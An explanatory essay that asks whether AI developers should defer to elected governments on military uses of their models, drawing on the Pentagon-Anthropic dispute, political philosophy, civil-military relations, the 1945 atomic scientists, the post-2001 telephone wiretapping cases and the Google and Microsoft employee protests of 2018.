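# Should AI companies defer to elected governments on national security?

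## The question, and the rule that experts advise while elected officials decide

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy artificial intelligence from private companies. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, awarded the American AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their products for military use (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*). The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. Developers set rules for how their models may be used, and some of those rules prohibit things that the law allows a military to do.

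Suppose a swarm of drones is flying towards a military base, too fast for human operators to shoot them all down. The Pentagon wants an AI system to choose and attack the drones without a human decision on each one, and the law permits this. The company that built the system objects because it thinks the system is too unreliable for the job. Should the company defer, meaning that it does what the government decides even though it thinks the decision is mistaken?

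Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised the example of the drone swarm in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over such rules. He told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, and that it is "not democratic" for one company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Anthropic accepted in a statement that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but it kept exceptions for mass domestic surveillance (the large-scale collection or analysis of information about a country's own residents without individual suspicion) and fully autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack). Both sides therefore agree that elected governments decide on war, but they disagree about what that means for a supplier. "The government" also consists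 of several bodies, and the president, the legislature, the courts and the voters behind them may want different things.

### What an objecting company can do

An adviser tries to change a decision but accepts whatever the government decides, while a veto stops the government from carrying out its decision. A company that objects to a use of its product has at least seven options, which fall at different points between advice and a veto.

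| What the company does | What the government can still do | Advice or veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises officials in private | Everything it planned | Advice |
| Criticises the use in public | Everything it planned, perhaps at a political price | Advice, to voters and legislators as well |
| Declines to sell | Buy elsewhere or build its own system | A veto only if no adequate substitute exists |
| Sets use limits in the contract | Reject the terms, or use another product for the excluded purposes | A veto over one product, to which the government agreed |
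| Builds technical limits into the product | Turn to other tools once it finds the limit | A veto over each blocked use |
| Cuts off a service already in use | Switch supplier, if there is time | A veto for as long as the switch takes |
| Disobeys a legal order | Enforce the order in court | A veto in defiance of the law |

The rule is hardest to apply to use limits, which are contract terms that rule out certain uses of a supplier's product. Officials agree to these terms when they sign the contract, so the supplier hasn't overruled them, but the terms also bind their successors, who may want something else. By contrast, an "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use the product for anything the law permits. Technical limits differ from both kinds of term because an official can break a contract and argue about the breach afterwards, but can't get output from a model that refuses the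 request.

Makers of older weapons had little opportunity to shape military decisions after the sale. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) recalls that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review target lists. According to Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026), makers largely lose control of a weapon once a government has paid for it and taken delivery, but suppliers of satellite links, cloud computing and AI do not. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list ways an AI supplier can still shape military decisions. It can write refusals into the model or the terms of service, change the model's behaviour in an update, suspend access, or raise the price. It may hold the only information that would explain why the model suppressed an answer. Over time, officers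 may also come to expect only what the dominant model will do. The argument is conceptual and has no data, but the list is useful because none of this requires bad intent, and even an ordinary product update can affect military decisions.

They also suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The same test helps to distinguish a veto from a mere refusal. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* describes the dispute as an ordinary procurement disagreement, in which companies choose what to sell, the military chooses what to buy, and either can go elsewhere. In that case a company that walks away isn't exercising a veto, but only if the military can buy from another supplier. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether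 the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, eight months after it blacklisted the company. They cited media reports that the military was struggling to remove the models from mission-critical systems. A refusal can therefore act as a veto at first and stop being one as alternatives become available, and how long this takes depends partly on how the government has designed its systems.

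If every leading supplier set the same limit, it would amount to a ban that no legislature passed, whereas one supplier's limit leaves the government free to use a competitor. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the Pentagon's position "an entirely defensible principle" because letting every contractor carve out "moral vetoes" would create a patchwork of private restrictions on the armed forces.

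Conscientious refusal means declining to take part in something one judges seriously wrong, without trying to stop others from doing it. A company may intend nothing more than this, but if it is the only capable supplier, its refusal still prevents the government from going ahead.

### Where the right to decide comes from

In his complaint, Michael assumes that elected governments have a right to make decisions that bind everyone, and that companies do not. This right, usually called democratic legitimacy, comes from being authorised by and answerable to the people those decisions bind. Philosophers disagree about why anyone should accept such decisions when they think them wrong, and the answer affects what a company is obliged to do.

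Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, holds that democratic decisions get their authority from public equality, which means that everyone can see that the society treats them as equals. People who live together need common laws, he argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), but they disagree about what justice requires, and each person's judgement is fallible and biased by limited experience. If some people simply impose their view, the rest have good reason to think that their interests count for less. An equal say in the decision shows everyone, including those who lose the vote, that they are treated as equals.

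Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, argues against giving more power to those who know more, because any standard for picking out the most competent would itself be partisan and open to dispute. The people it excluded could reasonably suspect that their interests had been given less weight. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that claimed the final say because it understands its models best. The developer may well understand them best, but the public never agreed that this kind of knowledge should settle questions of war.

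Christiano has put the point more sharply, describing disobedience to a democratic law as "in effect treating myself like a god or the others like children". The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes and disputes this line in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an excerpt from *Against Democracy* published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He classes it as a semiotic argument, one about what disobedience expresses. His doubt has some force when the disagreement is technical, since an engineer who says that a model will misidentify one target in twenty is not treating generals like children. It has less force if the engineer also decides for the generals that one in twenty is too many.

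On this account, the principle that gives democratic decisions their authority also limits it. A legislature that knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights no longer treats people publicly as equals, so its decision has no authority at all. Christiano's example is a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He argues that if a majority vote always carried some weight, it might outweigh so small a wrong, and he thinks it plainly does not. He lists privacy among the liberal rights, along with freedom of conscience, association and expression, so a surveillance programme could exceed the limit, while a disputed judgement about a weapon's reliability would not. But Christiano warns against extending the limit beyond clear violations, and he considers a court as the institution to enforce it.

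In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when it makes sense to follow someone else's directive rather than one's own judgement. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for a person if that person would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding alone. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons. Someone who reopens the question each time loses the benefit of having an authority.

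Raz accepted that authority of this sort is uneven. On drug safety, a government may have authority over most people but not over an expert pharmacologist, who already knows better. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind everyone they address, and he considers whether a law's democratic origin could close some of these gaps. Raz's test alone cannot show that it does, because the test depends on how well the subject acts, not on who voted, so a competent dictatorship could pass it.

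The test favors an AI company on some questions and officials on others. Like the pharmacologist, the company's engineers are better placed to judge how often a model fails and under what conditions. Officials are better placed to judge the enemy's intentions, secret intelligence and how one operation fits with others. The decision about the drone swarm requires both kinds of knowledge. The test also depends on who actually judges better, and a company with a product to sell and a reputation to protect is not the most reliable judge of that.

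Neither philosopher's argument is easy to apply here, because both write about laws and directives, and an offer to buy is neither. A company that turns down a contract disobeys nobody, and only the last of the seven courses in the table defies an order. Christiano (2010) tries to fill this gap in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, arguing that private firms must cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly even at some cost to their profits, and that this duty goes beyond faithful compliance with the law. He allows that the duty has limits. He is criticising firms that undermine public policy to protect their earnings, so a company that gives up revenue on moral grounds is a different case, though it may frustrate the assembly's aims just as much. Because the duty is tied to what the assembly wants, a company has a stronger duty to cooperate with a use of AI that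 Congress has debated and authorised than with one that is lawful only because Congress has never considered it.

### Civilian control and the "right to be wrong"

The armed forces are the most developed example of experts who advise while others decide. Under the principle of civilian control, elected officials and their appointees, not the military, decide on the use of force.

Samuel Huntington gave the classic statement of this rule in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). In his view, an officer should tell civilians what the country's military security requires, advise them on the military consequences of the options they are considering, and then carry out their decision even if it goes against his own military judgement. In return, civilians leave professional military matters to the officers, who stay out of politics. Huntington called this bargain objective control. Civilians have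 not always kept to it. Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt "interfered" extensively with military operations, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes, drawing on work by Eliot Cohen and Peter Feaver, and both were successful wartime presidents. American generals have never fully had a reserved professional sphere like the one an AI developer might like to claim, in which engineers decide what a model is fit for.

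Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, grants officers no such sphere. He treats civilians as principals and officers as their agents, as economists treat employers and employees, and concludes that civilians have a "right to be wrong". *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his version of the democratic claim: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". The public delegates authority to the government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. An officer who overrides a civilian order breaks that chain of delegation, even if the officer's plan is better.

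Officers have three reasons to accept that elected officials decide. First, an officer can estimate how many people an operation will kill and how likely it is to succeed, but whether the aim justifies the deaths and the risk is a question of values, and military training gives officers no special standing to answer it. Second, voters can remove a president who chooses badly, but not a general. Third, officers command armed troops, and an army that obeyed only when it agreed would hold the real power to decide. Officers do have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but an order is not unlawful just because it is unwise.

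Civilians' right to be wrong does not mean that they will usually be right, and it does not excuse them from listening to advice. It also takes effort to uphold. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, Feaver and Kohn (2021) observe that most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works.

Only part of this reasoning applies to a company. The points about values and voters both apply. Skill in training a model does not qualify someone to decide what a war is worth, any more than skill in commanding a division does. The fear of armed disobedience applies only weakly, because a software supplier cannot seize power by force, though it may be able to disable something that soldiers depend on.

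### The atomic scientists of 1945

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to make an atomic bomb, faced the same question in the summer of 1945, when they disagreed about what say they should have in the bomb's use.

On 11 June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, completed a report for the advisers of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that the scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They felt a duty to speak anyway because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They made a political argument that a surprise attack on Japan would lose the United States the trust it needed for an international agreement against nuclear war. They proposed to demonstrate the bomb to representatives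 of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and to use it on Japan afterwards only if the United Nations and public opinion at home approved. If no agreement was possible, they thought the case for early use was even weaker, because it would start an arms race sooner and shorten the American lead. They left the decision to the country's highest political leaders. A military censor altered their statement that it should not rest with "military tacticians alone".

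Stimson's advisers had their own scientific panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. It reported five days later and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the government that their colleagues were divided, that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems raised by the bomb. They were disclaiming any right to decide the largest political and military question of the war. They still gave their view on it because officials asked, although people often cite the disclaimer as a reason for experts to keep quiet.

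Edward Teller, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, thought scientists should say even less. He wrote to his colleague Leo Szilard on 2 July that the "accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and scientists could help only by making the facts known. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, prints the letter along with Teller's second thoughts. Some five decades later, Teller held that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had also been right that they knew too little about politics. He now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to President Truman. According to Wellerstein, the project had put no technical effort into that possibility, so when the panel said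 it could propose no convincing demonstration, nobody had tried to design one. Experts who leave a decision to others therefore still influence it through the options they choose to develop.

Szilard chose to petition the president. In his *cover letter* of July 4, 1945, he wrote that the public did not know there was a choice to make, and that this increased the scientists' responsibility, since only they could form an opinion. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which Szilard and 69 others signed on July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of peace and refused to surrender. Even then, Truman was to decide in the light of "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". The petition did not threaten to stop work, and even the most determined opponents of immediate use only gave advice.

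Neither Stimson nor Truman saw Szilard's petition, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that it go through official channels. It passed from Szilard to Compton to Groves's deputy to Groves, who held it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever read the Franck Report, and his advisers had in any case already recommended using the bomb without warning.

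Truman also never saw the results of a poll of the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 23 votes, or 15 percent, for the first option, which Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* describes as using the bomb "in the most effective military manner". Another 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use. Someone presented the figures to suggest that 87 percent favored some kind of military use. Few of the petition's signers kept working on weapons after the war. Some still had moral objections, and many could not get a security clearance. Project officials had sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that the officials meant to retaliate.

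The scientists had kept to the rule that experts advise and officials decide. The officials around Truman did not keep their side of it, and in July 1945 he made his choice without seeing these objections. Voters could not hold him to account until after Hiroshima, because they did not know the bomb existed. An elected official's right to be wrong is easiest to defend when he has heard the case against his decision and must answer for the result.

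### How a company differs from an officer or a government scientist

Like the Chicago scientists, an AI developer knows things about a new technology that officials may not, but its position differs from the scientists' in most other ways.

An AI company has taken no oath and is outside the chain of command. Military officers promise obedience when they join, and a president can dismiss a general who withholds it. A company must obey the law and fulfill its contracts with the state, but a president cannot dismiss its chief executive. The argument that officers must defer because they promised to therefore does not apply to the company. But the company also lacks the accountability that comes with that promise, so its freedom to refuse does not give it the right to direct policy.

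An AI developer also owns its model and, like any seller, may set terms for its use. The 1945 panel was literally right that scientists had no proprietary rights, since the government had paid for the bomb and the Army held it. Ownership also allows a company that supplies its model as a service to withdraw it. Szilard could write letters, but he never had that power.

A company, like a scientist, may leave. The atomic bomb would have gone ahead without any one physicist, but a company can take its tool with it, so the timing matters a great deal. The government has time to look elsewhere if the company declines at the outset, but withdrawing during an operation puts soldiers at risk.

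Finally, a company is much harder to silence. The Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime under the Espionage Act. A developer can brief members of Congress, talk to newspapers and go to court, so it can seldom say that refusal was its only way to be heard. Secret work is the exception, because a company may be unable to tell the public what it knows, or may not know what officials are doing with its product.

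## Phone companies and warrantless wiretapping, 2001 to 2008

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked American telephone companies to help with secret surveillance that President George W. Bush had authorised without a court's approval. The companies helped, but they could not raise the matter publicly and had only the executive's assurance that the programme was lawful.

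There was reason to doubt that the warrantless wiretapping was legal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after inquiries into surveillance abuses, requires officials to get an order from a secret court before they wiretap people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, after the September 11 attacks whether his agency could do more. Hayden replied that it could not under its existing powers. President Bush gave the agency new powers on 4 October 2001 and renewed them about every 45 days.

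Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the "form and legality" of the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the supporting opinions alone and without his supervisor's knowledge. Yoo argued that the 1978 act could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches that protect the nation. He did not mention a provision in the act that lifts the need for a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. That provision suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime.

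### The NSA's requests and the companies' answers

Much of what outsiders know about the companies comes from a working draft by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked. It was written for the agency's part of a larger investigation that Congress had ordered, as Savage (2016) explains in *A massive FOIA case that brought to light large amounts of information*. The draft identifies the companies only by letter.

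On 16 October 2001 Hayden wrote to Companies A, B and C. He asked for access to international traffic, aggregated call records, and data showing which computers were communicating. In practice the companies supplied the content of calls and emails that had one end abroad and a suspected link to al-Qaeda. Companies A and B also handed over records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, including those of a great many people who were not suspected of anything.

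Hayden assured the companies in a letter that the president had authorised the work with the attorney general's legal concurrence. The Justice Department then had no written opinion on the programme itself; Yoo's first is dated 2 November. The companies had started before they received Hayden's letter. The draft's dates conflict on exactly when, but according to the draft the NSA was receiving the content of calls by 7 October. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later told investigators that it was important for the companies to know the attorney general had approved. The NSA sent 147 such letters by the end of 2006, while telling companies that participation was voluntary.

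Several companies hesitated, usually because their lawyers feared lawsuits. Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal, but stayed out because of liability concerns. When Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA stopped seeking the company's help to avoid telling anyone else about the programme. Company C had cooperated for almost two years when it asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and a directive to comply. In August 2003, Ashcroft sent a letter that called the request for assistance lawful and directed the company to comply.

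After the programme became public, the press reported that Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, had refused to hand over call records without a court order. According to the NSA draft, the agency asked a firm labelled Company E for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The firm's chief executive agreed in February 2002, but talks continued into 2003 and its general counsel decided against taking part. Company E may have been Qwest, but the draft does not identify it.

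### March 2004

After Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003, the lawyers who took over his work, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found that his opinions misdescribed parts of the programme and could not support them. They persuaded James Comey, the deputy attorney general, who was in charge of the department while Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital. The authorisation would expire on 11 March 2004. Comey told the White House that he could not support renewing it unless it changed, and Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that he was risking "thousands" of lives. (The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though Hayden considered it a success.)

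On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room for him to sign. Comey testified that Ashcroft told them his legal objections, then said those objections did not matter because Comey was now the attorney general. Bush signed the renewal the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. In the new text, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode any contrary law, including the 1978 act.

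Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Mueller told Bush that he had his own obligation to make sure the FBI acted legally and that a presidential order alone could not satisfy it. On 17 March Bush agreed to stop the activities that the department thought unlawful. According to the NSA draft, the disputed activity was the bulk collection of internet metadata, the records of who communicates with whom.

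A company that wanted to defer to "the government" that week would have had to choose among several bodies. The White House thought the whole programme was legal, but the Justice Department thought part of it was illegal. Gonzales recalled that the congressional leaders briefed on 10 March agreed it should continue, but three of them, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, later denied there had been a consensus. The secret court's presiding judge knew about the programme but had no case in which to rule on it.

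On 12 March the NSA told the companies by letter that the president's counsel had approved the latest authorisation. Earlier letters had cited the attorney general. A careful lawyer could have noticed the change, but the dispute behind it was secret. Companies A, B and C kept supplying the content of calls until January 2007.

Goldsmith had advised Comey that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. It did not bind the telephone companies, which were outside that branch, and the 1978 act protected their customers' privacy. The companies were therefore freer than Mueller to refuse, but they knew much less about whether they should.

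### The lawsuits and the immunity of 2008

The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and customers sued AT&T and other companies that they believed had taken part. By October 2007, more than forty suits sought a total of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). The government claimed that whether a company had helped was itself a state secret, so a company could not present a good defence, even proof that it had refused to help.

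Federal law already protected a company that had either a court order or a written certification. The certification had to state that the law required no warrant or court order, that officials had met all statutory requirements, and that the company's assistance was required. According to the NSA draft, the attorney general sent Companies A, B and C certifications under that law on 24 January 2006, a month after the programme became public. The draft describes Hayden's earlier letters more loosely, as assurances that the president had authorised the work and that it was lawful.

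The committee recommended immunity anyway. Its members had read the letters and concluded that companies relying on them so soon after the attacks had acted in good faith. Intelligence agencies depend on private networks, and the members worried that companies held liable for trusting official assurances might later refuse lawful requests or insist on going to court each time. A phone company cannot verify a classified threat or overrule the attorney general on constitutional law, so if the assurance proves wrong, it seems fairer to hold the officials who gave it responsible. The committee left suits against the government untouched.

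Opponents answered that immunity would remove the companies' reason to check whether requests were lawful. In June 2008 Senator Russ Feingold called the bill "a capitulation" and complained that more than 70 senators still knew "virtually nothing" about the programme, according to the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). Fear of being sued had led Company C to ask for the attorney general's opinion and Company F to decline to take part, which supports the opponents' argument. The committee recognised the danger and limited the immunity to one past programme so that providers would keep using what it called their "unparalleled ability" to insist on proper legal papers. That limit preserves the legal incentive, but companies that have seen Congress grant immunity once may expect it to do so again.

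It is also easier to believe that the companies acted in good faith in October 2001 than in 2005, when they had had four years to ask for a court order. The immunity treated the whole period up to January 2007 the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House of Representatives had considered a narrower remedy. Courts would have heard the secret evidence under safeguards, so that companies could defend themselves and a judge could still decide whether they had broken the law.

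Congress granted the phone companies immunity in July 2008. Under § 1885a of the U.S. Code, a court must dismiss a suit if the attorney general certifies that the company received a written request from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency, indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The section does not specify who must have made that determination, so the letter that cited only the president's counsel also qualifies. The judge reviews whether substantial evidence supports the certification, which in practice means checking that the letters existed. The judge does not decide whether the surveillance was legal. If the attorney general declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the papers in private and cannot reveal the ground for dismissal.

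The same part of the code, which remains in force, also protects companies that act in the future under court orders, certifications and directives. In April 2024 Congress extended it to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*.

### Yahoo goes to court

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies to help with surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. These directives were binding, unlike most of the NSA's earlier letters, but a company could challenge them before the secret court. Yahoo wrote back that it did not intend to comply, according to the government's *Motion to Compel Compliance* (2014), which officials filed in November 2007 and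 released seven years later.

Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court ordered it to comply on 25 April 2008, as ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* recounts. Yahoo asked the court to pause the order while it appealed. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), dated 9 May 2008, officials asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused and Yahoo still did not comply. By the end of the twelfth week the total would have reached about $7.2 billion, equal to Yahoo's revenue for 2008, as the NZ Herald calculated. The court refused the pause, and Yahoo began to comply while its appeal went ahead.

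Yahoo lost its appeal against the government's surveillance directives in August 2008. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held in *In re Directives* that the government needs no warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance aimed at foreign powers or their agents abroad, provided the surveillance is reasonable, and that the directives met this standard. But the judges accepted that a provider may defend its customers' rights in court, which matters because the targets of secret surveillance seldom know that they have anything to challenge.

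A company that simply obeys lets the executive judge whether its own order is lawful, while one that persists in refusing makes that judgement itself. Yahoo let a court decide, then complied with the court's order while appealing it. It still deferred to the government, but to the judiciary rather than the president. This comes close to Christiano's view that a court should enforce the limits of democratic authority. Going to court also delays the government without stopping it. About five months passed between the government's motion and the court's order, which would be a long time in an emergency, though Yahoo's compliance during the appeal limited any further delay.

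Yahoo was at a disadvantage in the case. The government relied on classified procedures that the company never saw. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* quotes an account from Yahoo's side, which says the company first saw the April order four days after the ruling, received a copy on 5 May, and had to say that day whether it would comply. The NZ Herald printed the Justice Department's reply that it sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost, and refused to obey the court.

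In 2001 the phone companies had received only requests, so they had no order to contest. They could have asked for one. After the New York Times story, one provider told the NSA that it would rather have a court compel it to hand over call records. In May 2006 the secret court signed an order that gave the agency essentially the same access, according to the NSA draft. The collection continued, but a judge was now involved. A court decides only whether an order is lawful, so a company that thinks a lawful order is wrong still has to decide whether to obey it.

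### What "lawful" meant

Official views on whether the programme was legal kept changing after the companies had acted. In March 2004 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the 1978 act prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata, and four months later the secret court issued an order allowing nearly the same collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Surveillance Modernization Act, as Passed by the House of Representatives* reports that a federal judge in Michigan held the warrantless wiretapping unconstitutional in August 2006, but that an appeals court suspended her ruling. In January 2009 the Justice Department disowned Yoo's claim that the 1978 act did not apply to the president's wartime powers. By then Congress had given the government broader authority over international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged.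 A promise to permit "all lawful uses" would not have helped a phone company in 2001, because the company would still have had to decide whose view of the law to accept.

Congress granted the phone companies immunity without settling whether the programme had been lawful. It protected companies that had complied relying on official letters. The same section of the law also ended suits against companies that had given no help, so those that had insisted on better legal authority were no better off in court than those that had accepted the letters.

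## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Microsoft's pledge to elected governments

In the wiretapping cases, a few executives and lawyers decided in secret whether to help the government. In 2018, employees of Google and Microsoft openly urged their companies to turn down military work. Google gave up its Project Maven contract. Microsoft kept selling to the military, and its leaders argued that a company should not withhold technology from elected institutions.

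### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google won a contract to identify and classify objects in moving and still images, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). By the end of 2017, people had labelled the objects in about 150,000 images, and the software learned from these examples to mark similar objects in new footage. The officers who ran the project described it as support for human decisions. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the analysis fed into the choice of targets, so an engineer who improved the software might be helping to kill someone.

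Google employees wrote in an open letter, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports 3,000 signers, while IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports roughly 4,000. Google's management resisted at first, and several employees resigned. The company then decided not to renew the Project Maven contract, which was worth an estimated $9 million. Google kept working until the contract ended, so the Pentagon had time to find another supplier.

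Google also published AI principles that year, with a section on applications it would not pursue. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a former research scientist there. These limits were narrower than what the employees had demanded. Google could have argued that Maven was still allowed, because software that picks out objects in a video has many uses besides injuring people. According to Turner, the principles did lead Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018.

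After Google withdrew from Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and other contractors joined. The project's budget grew from about $70 million at the start to $221 million in fiscal 2020, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling for Maven's main system to $1.3 billion. American forces used Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. They used it for targeting again in the 2026 war with Iran, and by then the system included Anthropic's model Claude.

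Google's exit therefore changed who supplied the military much more than what the military did. It may have slowed the project for a while, but Maven's later growth makes any lasting effect hard to see. Other suppliers were willing. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its contracting rules. Employees who wanted Google out of the business of war got what they asked for, but the withdrawal did not keep AI out of targeting, which some may have wanted.

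The exit did affect Google's standing with the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract. They worried it might "bow out again".

### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft faced a similar demand in October 2018. CRN's *Microsoft President On U.S. Military Contracts* recounts that anonymous employees published an appeal to the company not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's project to rebuild its computing infrastructure in the cloud. Google had dropped its bid for the same contract.

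Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied within two weeks in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that the American military would have access to the best technology the company created. Microsoft would raise its concerns about AI in war through the country's "civic and democratic processes", which meant pressing for laws and policies across the government. Employees who did not want to work on a project could ask to move to another. Smith was deferring to the civilian authorities that he said the military answers to, and he named Congress and the courts among them as well as the executive branch.

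He also argued on practical grounds that new weapons technology raises hard ethical questions, which governments will not handle wisely if the people who understand the technology best "withdraw from the conversation". He thought a company that leaves the market has less chance to influence the rules.

Four months later, Microsoft employees wrote a letter objecting to a contract to supply the Army with HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The Army wanted it for combat as well as training, to increase soldiers' "lethality", and might buy around 100,000 headsets, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash*. At least 50 employees signed the letter at first. They wrote that they had not joined Microsoft to make weapons and demanded "a say in how our work is used", as Tech.co's *Microsoft Employees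 Protest US Army Contract* quotes them. They also called the company's ethics review for AI "not robust enough", according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused to cancel the HoloLens military contract. He told CNN Business that Microsoft was "not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019). He added that the question was how to be "a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy", not what 100 people wanted.

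Smith and Nadella together set out most of the position that companies should advise but not veto, more than seven years before the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept it. Under this position, elected institutions decide, and the company argues its case but supplies the product either way. Employees who object may decline to work on the project, but it goes ahead without them. Huntington expected much the same of military officers.

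Smith warned about autonomous weapons but did not say whether Microsoft would help build them. The company also gave up most of its bargaining power by promising its best technology before any rules existed, because officials could then ignore its advice and lose nothing. Nadella's phrase is imprecise, since Americans elect a president and a Congress but not an army. A headset contract may reflect a choice that few elected officials have examined. By Christiano's argument, a company would have a weaker duty to cooperate in such a case.

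It is also unclear which countries the promise covers. Smith made it to the American military and wrote that Microsoft would have to work through the issues in other countries. Nadella's reason applies to every democracy, yet in 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military, which also answers to an elected government.

The offer of a transfer only partly protects employees' consciences. It spares them from future work on a project but gives them no control over what they have already built. The HoloLens employees complained about this because the Army wanted a product that already existed.

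### Whether the advice changed policy

Microsoft did give advice when, for example, Smith testified on technology and defence before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) in February 2021. It is much harder to find a rule on military AI that exists because Microsoft asked for one. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April 2026, more than seven years after Smith promised to press for such laws, that Congress had yet to act and that company contracts remained open to loopholes. Smith justified staying in the market by the influence it would bring, but there is little public evidence of that influence. Advice often works in private, so this does not prove that Microsoft's advice failed.

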